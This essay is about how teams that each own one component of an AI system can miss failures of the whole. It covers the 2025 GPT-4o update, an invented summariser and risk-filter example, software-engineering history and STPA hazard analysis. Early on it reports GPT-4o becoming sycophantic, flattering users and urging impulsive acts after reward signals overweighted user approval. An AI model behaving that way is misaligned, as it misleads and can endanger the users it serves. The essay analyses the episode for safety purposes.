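# How staff who each own one part of an AI system can miss failures of the whole, and what helps them see these failures

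## Components, their owners and hazards that arise between them

Companies that run large AI systems divide the work among many teams. One team gathers training data, another designs the reward signals that shape the model's behaviour, and others look after memory, safety filters, the app or the servers. Each team tests its own part, but some failures appear only when the parts run together. The people who know each part best can miss these failures because nothing looks wrong in their own tests. Engineers encountered this problem in telephone networks, aircraft and spacecraft well before AI companies began to publish their own cases.

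### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. In a short notice on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

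OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year. For each one, engineers typically tested many small training adjustments separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it before launch. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

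The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

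OpenAI did test the combined model. Its offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of that process. The remaining check was hands-on testing by experienced staff. Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these concerns against the good test results. It launched the model and later described that decision as the wrong call.

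The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they tried to soften the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, the software developer Willison (2025) compared that account to a good postmortem of a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. For a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to OpenAI's account,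 hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that before launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel about the new version's sycophancy. The reporters also give a simpler cause, which is that OpenAI put too much weight on exchanges users liked when it trained the model.

Even if one badly set weight explains the episode, and the owner of that reward signal could perhaps have caught it alone, the problem still seems to be partly about how the parts fit together, because a weight is too heavy only in relation to the other signals. A stronger reason to doubt that the combination of changes made in April caused the episode is that the March version OpenAI restored was itself too sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The combination therefore can't be the whole cause. Retraining the model with one change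 left out at a time would help a lot to settle the question, but OpenAI reports no such experiment in its account. Based on what the company itself says, it is reasonable to treat the combination as a likely contributor.

### Terms

A few terms make it possible to say more exactly what kind of failure this was.

- A component is one part of an AI system that people can build, test and change on its own, such as a model, a reward signal, a filter or a prompt.
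- A component owner is the engineer or team responsible for one component and its tests.
- An interface is the set of things that the owners of other components may rely on about a component: its inputs, its outputs and its guarantees.
- A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable.
- A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad enough conditions.
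- An interaction hazard is a hazard that arises from how components combine, even when each meets its own specification.

The distinction between hazard and loss comes from safety engineering. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate it with a nuclear power plant that releases radioactive material. The release is the hazard, because engineers can control it. Deaths are the loss, and they depend partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which engineers can't control. For a chatbot, the hazard might be that the assistant endorses whatever a user tells it. The user being in a mental health crisis is then the outside condition, like the wind, and the harm to that person is the loss. Leveson and Thomas also warn against writing hazards as the names of broken parts ("brake failure"), because an analyst who starts from a broken part tends to overlook causes in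 which no part breaks.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander was such a case. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced brief false signals, which was expected. The landing software treated those signals as proof of touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which some part does not meet its requirements. According to the handbook, the software was not supposed to be running at that stage of the descent, which is perhaps why nobody had written the false signals into its requirements, but the software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor.

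When a part breaks, its owner's tests can in principle show the fault. Making a part more reliable is a real improvement against that kind of failure, but more reliable legs would not have saved the lander.

The line is blurrier with machine learning, because nobody can write down in full what a learned component should do. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses an image-captioning system made of three models: one detects objects, one writes candidate sentences and one picks the best. Given a photo of a teddy bear, the system produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though the picture contained no computer. When researchers corrected the object detector's output by hand, the caption got worse and described a person wearing glasses. The sentence-writing model had apparently treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and substituted a person. Without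 a specification for each model, there is no clear way to decide which of the three was at fault. Saying that each component of an AI system meets its specification therefore usually has to mean that each passes its owner's tests, which is a much weaker claim.

A sceptic could argue that every interaction hazard is really a bad specification. Kästner and colleagues more or less agree, noting that engineers can usually point afterwards to a specification that should have anticipated the interaction. This helps to assign blame, but it doesn't tell an owner beforehand what the specification is missing.

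### An invented example: the summariser and the risk filter

In a hypothetical chat assistant with a memory, one team owns a summariser, which condenses each long conversation into notes. Another team owns a risk filter, which looks for statements suggesting that a user may be in danger and alerts a human reviewer.

The summariser's owner tests it and finds that 95% of facts survive into the notes. Only 60% of passing remarks, the things people mention on the way to something else, survive, but they are rare enough that the overall figure stays high. If 1,000 facts include 100 passing remarks, the summariser keeps 60 of those and 890 of the other 900, for a total of 950. The filter's owner tests the filter and finds that it catches 98% of the worrying statements in the text it receives.

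Now suppose that, to save computing costs, the filter receives only the notes. A worrying passing remark has to survive the summary and then trip the filter:

0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588

The system catches about 59% of worrying passing remarks, but both owners' tests still pass. An engineer who multiplied the two headline figures would expect it to catch about 93% (0.95 × 0.98) and would see little cause for alarm.

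A perfect filter would raise the total only from 59% to 60%, because 40 of every 100 such remarks never reach it. Giving the filter the original conversation would raise the total to 98% without improving either component, but it would cost more to run, and the decision may not belong to either owner.

The 59% is also based on the assumptions that the summariser keeps worrying remarks at the same rate as other passing remarks, and that the filter works as well on notes as on people's own words. If the summariser turns "I don't see the point of any of this any more" into "user is feeling low", the true figure is worse.

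Researchers regard the general problem as unsolved. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists among its open questions whether safety policies still hold after summarisation, translation or compression. The survey is mainly about security, and in its version of the problem an attacker chains together the weaknesses of defences that each work well in isolation. The invented assistant can fail without an attacker, because people often mention important things in passing.

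### Why nobody can test every combination

Testing components together can reveal hazards between them in a small system, but the number of combinations grows quickly as components are added. A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. If each component can be either on or off (or in its old or new version), there are 2 to the power *n* possible systems. For 12 components, that gives 66 pairs, 220 triples and 4,096 on/off combinations. At one full evaluation a day, testing all 4,096 would take more than eleven years.

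A system can have more than twelve components. Kästner and colleagues mention that Baidu's Apollo self-driving system combined 18 learned models, and 18 components have 262,144 on/off combinations. These counts leave out a lot, including the weight of each reward signal and the order in which components run, which affects how some of them behave.

Engineers therefore choose what to test. According to Kästner and colleagues, they commonly go through pairs of components by hand and look for shared resources or conflicting goals. The summariser and the filter are one pair out of 66, and a competent reviewer would probably pick it, since one feeds the other. But that reviewer could still miss the problem, because a joint test on a representative mix of facts would give a result near 93%, and only a test built around passing remarks would give 59%. The number of combinations is a real obstacle,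 but it doesn't fully explain why such problems are missed.

Some hazards also cannot be represented by a list of one-to-one links. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it when they combine their capabilities. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company, together they have both of the abilities needed to leak data. A diagram with arrows only from one capability to another cannot show this, because an arrow from reading records to leaking data would wrongly imply that reading is enough. The paper's counterexample needs just three capabilities and is described as intentionally minimal. It shows that safe parts do not always make a safe whole, but not how often real systems fail in this way.

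### Properties that nobody stated

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist Rushby describes two ways a system can fail even when its team has verified everything it set out to verify.

Rushby calls one of these hazards unanticipated interactions. Engineers prove that components A and B together deliver a property P, and that A and C together deliver a property Q. They then run all three. Some behaviour of C, perhaps a malfunction, disturbs the exchange between A and B, and P no longer holds, even though A and B behave correctly and C still does what Q requires. In Rushby's notation, A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P.

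Unanticipated requirements are the other way failures arise. Engineers require properties P, Q and R of the whole design and verify all of them, but the system fails on a property S that nobody wrote down. Rushby points out that they would have found the failure if they had tried to verify S. Thinking of S is hard, often because it can only be described in terms of the whole system. The term "collision", for example, doesn't apply to a car's brakes or steering taken separately. Similarly, "a person at risk goes unnoticed" is not a property of a summariser, so its owner has no particular reason to test for it. Checking all 66 pairs against the stated properties would still miss S.

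The GPT-4o update doesn't quite fit this description, because people had already stated the property at issue. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI lacked a measurement of sycophancy that could stop a launch.

How much these hazards matter depends on how reliable the system has to be. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby (2011) observes that engineers quite successfully predict a system's properties from those of its components "most of the time". That is good enough for a laptop that occasionally freezes, but not for properties that must hold all the time, such as safety. He says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only whole aeroplanes and engines. The scores that AI component owners report,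 such as 95% or 98%, almost by definition describe components that work most of the time but not always.

### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

Machine learning adds a difficulty of its own. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls it the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes all its inputs together, so if one input starts to behave differently, the importance of every other input may shift. Changes to training settings or data selection can have the same effect. The paper is about the prediction systems of its time, but the principle carries over to reward signals fairly directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the other signals share 0.3. If a team adds a new signal with a weight of 0.3 and leaves the other weights alone,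 the primary reward's share of the total weight falls from 70% to about 54%, although its owner has changed nothing.

Sculley and colleagues also tied the problem to ownership. Often one team owns a signal and another owns the model that uses it, so the signal can change at any time without the model team's involvement. If a signal has been slightly wrong for months, the model has probably adapted to the error, so even a correction can make the model less accurate if it is unannounced.

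The slogan that every change alters everything is too strong if taken literally. Companies constantly ship updates, which they couldn't do if every change affected everything to an important degree. Kästner and colleagues argue for a more moderate reading. People divide complex systems into parts because no one can hold the whole in mind. They know the divisions are imperfect, but the divisions work most of the time. Problems come from the interactions that remain between the parts, and a few of these are severe.

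There are three main views on how to deal with hazards that arise between components. The first keeps component ownership and tries to improve it through clearer interfaces, more testing of the assembled system and information hiding, the design rule that owners rely on a component's interface and never on its internals. Supporters of the second view think the analysis should start from the losses instead of the components. They work down from the losses through who controls what, most often using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The third view is more pessimistic. It holds that organisations unintentionally hide hazards from themselves and that some interactions are impossible to foresee. Rushby cites an early version of this view, Charles Perrow's argument that complex interactions and tight coupling between parts are the primary causes of disasters in every field of engineering.

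The three views differ on how much an engineer who owns one component can predict about the whole system, and on whether an organisation's structure determines which faults it misses. They also lead to different advice about how to present information to staff and how much of the system a company should let each employee see.

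## The case for component ownership, clear interfaces and testing

Nobody can hold a large system in mind, so people who favour component ownership want each engineer to know other components only through their interfaces. They also test the assembled system, release it to a few users first and keep the previous version ready to restore.

On this view, owners don't have to foresee every hazard that arises when components interact. Precise interfaces leave fewer interactions to foresee, and testing and gradual release are meant to catch unforeseen hazards before they harm many people.

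In the invented chat assistant, a more precise interface would have specified how many passing remarks the summariser loses. The risk filter's owner could then have objected without knowing how the summariser works. A supporter of component ownership would therefore blame the failure on a badly written interface and want the two owners to write a better one.

### Parnas's two ways to divide a program

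When the computer scientist David Parnas proposed information hiding in the early 1970s, programmers could already write one module, his word for a component, with little knowledge of the code in the others. Yet Parnas (1972) pointed out in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that the systems people most often cited as troubled were highly modular. He thought the trouble lay in how designers had divided the systems into modules. He used "module" to mean a responsibility that someone takes on, which is close to what component ownership means here.

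His main example is a program that produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index. The program reads lines of text and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then lists all the shifts in alphabetical order. From the line "safe parts fail", it would produce:

- fail safe parts
- parts fail safe
- safe parts fail

Parnas took a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, asked readers to treat it as a large project, and compared two ways of dividing the work.

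In the first division, each module performs one step of the processing. An input module stores the lines in memory, packing four characters into each machine word. A circular shift module builds a table that records where each shift starts, an alphabetiser sorts the table and an output module prints the result. A master control module runs the others in order. The modules share tables in memory, so their owners must all know the tables' layout.

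In the second division, only a new line storage module deals with how lines are stored in memory. The other modules get text by calling its functions, such as CHAR(*r*, *w*, *c*), which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. The circular shifter offers a similar function, so other modules can read the shifts as if they were stored lines. The alphabetiser's function ITH(*i*) returns the number of the shift that comes *i*th in alphabetical order, and the module's owner decides how and when to do the sorting.

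Parnas then listed five design decisions that were likely to change and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the first division | Modules affected in the second division |
|---|---|---|
| The input format | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | Every module | Line storage |
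| Keeping a table of shifts instead of writing them out | Circular shift, alphabetiser, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Alphabetiser and output, at least | Alphabetiser |

The second division also lets people start work sooner, because they only have to agree on function names and parameters, while the first requires the groups to design the shared tables together. Parnas thought the second was easier to understand one module at a time, though he called this his subjective judgement.

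The two finished programs could be identical when they run, but they differ in how much each person has to know to change them safely.

The comparison is persuasive, but it is one designer's analysis of a small program, and Parnas counted the modules that a change affects, not the faults people make. The safety benefit is indirect. A change that stays inside one component can't surprise another owner, as long as the interface covers everything that owner relies on.

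That condition is hard to meet, and Parnas identified an error in his own design. The circular shifter's interface specified a particular order for the shifts, which no other module needed and which ruled out some simpler designs. For interaction hazards, an interface that specifies too little is more worrying than one that specifies too much, as his did. If the line storage interface doesn't specify speed, a new version could return the right characters and still be far too slow for the module that calls it.

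### Brooks and the OS/360 workbook

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, worried about this kind of mistake, in which each decision is sensible within its own component. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) describes a programmer who runs into problems with a function that moves parts of a program in and out of memory. The programmer lets it run more slowly because, according to statistics, applications will rarely use it. Meanwhile, a colleague is designing a major part of the operating system's supervisor, which depends critically on the speed of that function.

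Brooks wanted everyone to hear about such changes. On OS/360 every programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which contained the objectives, specifications (including internal ones) and memoranda. In less than six months the workbook was about five feet thick. Around 150 changed pages arrived each day, and filing them took a significant part of the working day. The project switched to microfiche, which saved a million dollars and shrank each copy from three cubic feet to a sixth of a cubic foot. Brooks was pleased with the change but noted that the tedious filing had at least made people read the new pages.

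He knew of Parnas's proposal and thought it sound design, as long as all the interfaces were complete and precise. But he called relying on perfect interfaces "a recipe for disaster". He preferred an information system that would expose interface errors and prompt people to correct them.

In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) wrote, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He had become convinced that information hiding was the only way to raise the level of software design. He thought further progress would have to come from building programs out of large, ready-made pieces, which programmers can do only if they don't have to study the inside of each one. He also thought Parnas's approach coped better with change.

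These reasons concern productivity and change, and have little to do with catching faults between components. Brooks kept much of his original worry about faults. He wrote that either approach can lead to disaster, and that hiding the detailed meaning of an interface leads to system bugs. Programmers who can look at the other side of an interface know what they are working with. He also cited Harlan Mills, who had argued that colleagues spot flaws in each other's work when all of it is open to view.

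The concession doesn't settle how much owners should know about each other's components. Parnas's rule works for the slow function only if someone thought to include speed in the interface. But people could easily miss a note about the change in that day's 150 pages. It is probably better to state the speed in the interface and tell the people who rely on that speed whenever it changes, rather than send everything to everyone.

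### Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis

Organisations also exist partly to limit what people need to tell each other. Brooks counted the pairs of workers who might have to communicate. A team of 100 programmers has 4,950 such pairs. When the work is divided, most of them never need to talk. The division in turn affects the design of the system.

The computer scientist Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that organisations are bound to produce designs that copy their own communication structures. One of his examples was the military-style organisation, where people may communicate only along the lines of command, so the system they design comes to look like the organisation chart. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The magazine *Datamation* published it in April 1968, and Brooks later named the idea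 Conway's law.

Researchers have since tested a broader version, the mirroring hypothesis, which predicts that ties between people in an organisation will match the technical dependencies between the parts they work on. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, give the example of Alice, Bob and Carol, who each have a task. Bob's task depends on Alice's, so the hypothesis predicts a tie between the two of them, such as regular communication, a shared location or a common employer. It predicts no such tie for Carol.

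A company may put people together because their components depend on each other, but communication between people can also shape how their components connect. Conway reasoned that two components rarely work together by chance, so a working connection is evidence that their designers talked and agreed on an interface. Colfer and Baldwin add that designers who have not talked may still have built in latent dependencies, which can make the system break down. An interaction hazard is often a latent dependency.

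Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, mostly from 2000 to 2015. Of these, 68 examined whether mirroring occurs and 74 examined whether mirrored organisations perform better. Among the studies of firms and industries in the first group, 70% found strong evidence of mirroring, 22% found partial evidence and 8% found none. The sample is broad but not random. Software is the subject of 39 studies, and cars, semiconductors, computers and aircraft are also common.

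But in open collaborative projects, most of them open-source software, 56% of the studies that looked for mirroring did not support the hypothesis. Colfer and Baldwin think that digital tools let contributors coordinate in other ways. In an earlier version of the review, *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2010), they called one of these ways "actionable transparency", which means roughly that people can see the whole design and act on what they see. This is closer to Brooks's workbook than to Parnas's rule, and it seems to work better with modern tools than it did on paper.

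Companies that assemble complex products from many suppliers' parts are another exception. They divide the tasks along component lines, but they know about much more than the parts they make because they have to coordinate all the suppliers. Colfer and Baldwin call this partial mirroring and think it is probably the better strategy where technology changes quickly. Firms that mirror the current design too strictly can fall into a "trap" and miss innovations that change how the parts fit together. Colfer and Baldwin also warn that designers who divide a system before they understand its dependencies will miss some of them, so the whole system may fail.

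The review gives component ownership some support, because firms commonly organise themselves around the parts of their products and save effort by doing so. But a common arrangement isn't necessarily safe, and performance in these studies mostly means commercial or technical success. Statistics on code ownership and faults are better evidence on safety. The exceptions suggest that at least some people need to know more than their own component requires.

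### Models without specifications

Parnas's rule depends on interfaces that owners can trust, and machine learning makes such interfaces much harder to write. Kästner and colleagues explain why by comparing the image-captioning system with tax software. Suppose the tax software has one component for income, one for deductions and one that writes the return. Each component's output is either right or wrong for a given input, so an engineer can find the source of a wrong return by checking the components in turn. Fixing that component may expose a mistake elsewhere, but it shouldn't make a correct return wrong.

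A captioning system gives engineers no such assurance, as the teddy bear caption showed. For another picture, which contained no blender, the same system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The object detector had reported a blender with low confidence. The language model wrote an implausible sentence about it and ranked that sentence 108th of 500. The final model, which picks the caption, selected it anyway. All three components performed slightly badly, so no single owner was clearly at fault.

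A serious objection to relying on interfaces alone is that they can leave out much of what downstream models depend on. The interface of a learned model typically gives the form of its inputs and outputs and an average accuracy, but not the particular mistakes the model tends to make.

Kästner and colleagues nevertheless regard the difference from ordinary software as one of degree. Most software specifications are informal or incomplete, and engineers have learned to build useful systems anyway. One approach is to specify only part of a component's behaviour and test that part in the assembled system. Kästner and colleagues describe two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the weather tag. The weather plugin's owner can catch this, even without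 having heard of the smiley plugin, by writing a test that must pass whatever other plugins are installed. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car's traffic-light detector could require it to find obvious traffic lights in a test set whichever other components are running.

Engineers can also design for interactions that nobody has identified. They can isolate components so that one has few ways to affect another, or decide in advance how to resolve conflicts between components. If several components of a self-driving car output different speeds, the car can take the lowest. Kästner and colleagues think this kind of design is probably the most powerful strategy available. However, someone has to know which output is safe. The lowest speed is usually a good choice for a car, but it's hard to say what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's conflicting reward signals.

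### Tracing a failure back to a component

When a test of the assembled system fails, someone has to work out which owner should act. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) describes a method for doing this without complete specifications. It builds on metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs stay consistent when an engineer alters the input. An engineer may not know the correct output for a photograph, but can still require that adding light fog to the photograph not make new objects appear in the output.

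The method, State-based Execution Trace Analysis, works as follows:

1. For each component, an engineer writes checks that compare its output on an original input with its output on an altered one.
2. The software runs the whole system on the original input. It records which components ran, what each received and what each returned.
3. It alters the input, for example by adding fog or noise, and runs the system again.
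4. It compares the two runs. A component scores 1 if it passes all its checks and 0 if it fails any of them.
5. It multiplies the components' scores together. One zero makes the product zero, and the test then counts as a system failure.
6. After many tests, it calculates each component's share of the failures.

The last step uses two formulas. The failure contribution of component *i* is

FC*ᵢ* = (system failures in which component *i* failed a check) ÷ (all system failures)

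and its attribution score is its share of the total over all *m* components:

α*ᵢ* = FC*ᵢ* ÷ (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FC*ₘ*)

In an invented example, a system has two components and fails 200 tests. An object detector fails its checks in 150 of them and a sign reader in 100, so both fail in 50. The detector has a failure contribution of 0.75 and an attribution score of 0.6, and the sign reader has 0.5 and 0.4. The detector's owner would investigate first. The full algorithm also gives a component an extra point for each failed test in which it ran on only one of the two inputs.

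Chowdhury and D'Souza tried the method on three systems. The main one is a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which an object detector passes certain signs and signals to five classifiers. They altered railway photographs with simulated weather, blur and noise. Only two of the five classifiers ran during the experiment. The detector had the highest score under every type of alteration they list. In fog, it scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. These figures are hard to interpret because the scores should add up to 1 by the formula, but they add up to 0.25 for one type of noise and 1.05 for changes in brightness. They may be failure rates that nobody converted into shares.

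The second system combines three image classifiers that work independently. The method estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. It ranked the custom-built classifier as the least accurate, at an estimated 81.33%, but another classifier, VGG16, had a slightly lower measured accuracy (79.84% against 80.00%). This is a small error. A more important limitation is that the classifiers don't depend on each other, so the experiment can't show whether the method traces faults from one component to the next. The third system reads text in photographs. For the seven images listed in the paper, the text stayed within two character edits of the original in about 61% of the altered versions on average. This figure measures how robust the system is but doesn't identify which component is at fault.

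None of the three experiments plants a known fault in one component to see whether the method finds it, which would be a better test. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their work as early-stage and say that the scores show correlation, not cause. They also warn that a small error in one component may pass that component's checks and make a later component fail.

That could happen with the chat assistant. Suppose an engineer rewrites a conversation centred on a worrying statement so that the statement becomes a passing remark. The summariser still keeps most of the facts, so it passes its check. The filter no longer raises an alert, so it fails its check. The filter would get all the blame, although the summariser causes nearly all such losses. And if nobody had written a check with passing remarks in mind, every component would score 1 and the test would count as a success. The method can help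 owners find the source of a failure only if they have already thought to check for it.

### Gradual release and rollback

No set of tests covers everything that users do, so Kästner and colleagues recommend also evaluating the whole system in production, against goals such as customer satisfaction. Gradual release makes this less risky. Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations a day, and a new version behaves dangerously in one of every 10,000. The company should expect about 100 dangerous conversations on the first day if it releases the new version to everyone, but about one if it starts with 1% of conversations.

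There is a cost, because a small release also produces less evidence. With 10,000 conversations, the chance that the problem occurs at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

so more than a third of the time the first day would pass without any sign of trouble. After three days the chance rises to about 95%. A company that wants to catch rare hazards this way has to wait, and some hazards take longer still. A fault in an assistant's memory, for instance, may appear only after weeks of use.

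Someone also has to recognise the problem when it occurs, but the small trial of the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy. Restoring the previous version limits the damage only if that version does not have the same fault, and the restored version of GPT-4o also showed sycophancy.

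## The case for analysing the whole system from the top down

Tests, gradual release and rollback only help if someone knows what problems to look for. Engineers who prefer a top-down analysis try to identify the problems first. They list the outcomes they can't accept, then work down to the people, teams and software whose actions could cause them. The best-known version comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT.

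### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's basic claim in *Engineering a Safer World* is that safety is "a system property, not a component property" (quoted in the blog post *System safety engineering*, 2014). If she is right, engineers can't make a system safe just by perfecting every component. They also have to limit how the components affect each other and make sure that someone or something enforces the limits. She describes this as treating safety as a control problem instead of a reliability problem in another passage, quoted in a later post, *System safety* (2018).

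Leveson and Thomas use air traffic to explain what they mean by control. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many planes might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, even if each airline's schedule was sensible. Air traffic controllers prevent this by enforcing constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An airline can't meet that constraint just by improving its own planes, because it applies to all the planes jointly.

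Studying parts separately works for some properties. Engineers can find a machine's weight by adding up the weights of its parts. According to Leveson and Thomas, this approach is sound if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on each other, and interact in ways that engineers can examine pair by pair. They accept that older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions. Systems with a lot of software often don't meet them. In the invented chat assistant, for instance, putting the summariser before the risk filter changes the text the filter receives.

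One of their examples involves car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the parked rental cars disabled themselves and nobody could drive them off. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the devices, the cars and the ferries had all worked as designed.

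*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The ferries show why it isn't sufficient. To see why it isn't necessary, suppose the risk filter often crashed but each crash sent the whole conversation to a human reviewer. The filter would be unreliable, yet users at risk might be safer than they are now.

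In Leveson's model of accidents, a controller is any person, team or piece of software that acts to keep a process within its limits. Dobbe lists four conditions for control:

- The controller has a goal, including the safety constraints it must enforce.
- It can act on the process.
- It can observe the state of the process through feedback.
- It has a model of the process, which Leveson calls a process model.

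The risk filter meets the first two conditions, because it is meant to find users who may be in danger and it can alert a reviewer. But it receives only the summariser's notes, so it can't observe what users said. Its process model is therefore wrong whenever a worrying remark is missing from the notes.

Leveson argues that accidents often happen when a controller's process model doesn't match the real process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains the loss of the Mars Polar Lander this way. The computer's process model indicated that the spacecraft had landed before it actually had, so the computer shut off the engines, which would have been the right action after landing.

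People can also act wrongly when a system gives them poor feedback. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in a real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots braked harder and for longer. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but the best solution was to add the missing movement to the software.

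Leveson also thinks that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the two decades before her book came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Dobbe repeats this claim but gives no count to support it. If the claim is even roughly true, component owners who test their software against its requirements will miss most of the serious problems.

### FMEA and fault trees

Long before Leveson, engineers looked for hazards with methods that many still use. Two of the most common are FMEA and fault trees.

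In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the components, the ways each one can fail and the effect of each failure on the system. For the chat assistant, one line might be "summariser drops a fact" and another "filter misses a worrying statement". The analyst can then rate each line by probability and severity, and deal with the worst ones first.

A fault tree begins with an unwanted event at the top. The analyst works down through the failures that could cause it and joins them with AND and OR gates. Any one of the failures below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while all the failures below an AND gate must happen. For the event "a worrying remark goes unnoticed", the tree would have an OR gate above two failures, the summariser dropping the remark and the filter missing it. If the failures are independent, the probability of the top event calculated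 from the two owners' headline figures is about 7%. For passing remarks the true figure is about 41%, nearly six times as high.

The tree is fine, but one of its numbers is wrong for this purpose. An analyst who knew that the summariser drops 40% of passing remarks could put that figure in and get the right answer. The older methods can therefore find the hazard, but they give the analyst little reason to look for it, because a summariser is supposed to leave things out and dropping a passing remark doesn't count as a failure.

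Assuming that failures are independent can also mislead people. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but when a battery malfunctioned, the unit that powered this system also shut down. Multiplying the small chance of a battery malfunction by the small chance of the smoke system failing would therefore have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing together.

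Fault trees and Leveson's method both start at the top, but they differ mainly in what the analyst accepts as a cause. The causes in a fault tree are usually failures, while those in Leveson's method also include a sensible action taken in the wrong circumstances, or a decision by someone who lacked the right information.

### STPA's four steps, applied to the summariser and the filter

STPA puts Leveson's ideas into a procedure. The analyst works through four steps and goes back to earlier ones as the design changes.

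**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The company first decides which losses it wants to prevent. For the chat assistant there might be two: a user comes to harm that timely help could have prevented (L-1), and a user loses privacy for no good reason (L-2). The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- H-1: A user has made a worrying statement, and no reviewer finds out in time. (L-1)
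- H-2: Reviewers have more alerts than they can read. (L-1)
- H-3: Reviewers are reading conversations that give no cause for concern. (L-2)

Each hazard can be rewritten as a constraint. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) does this by changing a statement about what an AI agent might do into one about what it must not do. H-1 would give the company the rule that a reviewer must learn of every worrying statement in time to help. With the assistant as it stands, nobody would find out if this rule were broken, so the company could add a second rule, such as "if a worrying statement goes unreviewed, staff must find out and respond".

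H-1 is the kind of property that engineers in Rushby's account forget to write down, because it doesn't belong to any one component. STPA requires them to write such properties down before they look at the components. The list also shows that reducing one hazard can worsen others. If the company sent every conversation to a reviewer, it would remove H-1 but make H-2 and H-3 much worse.

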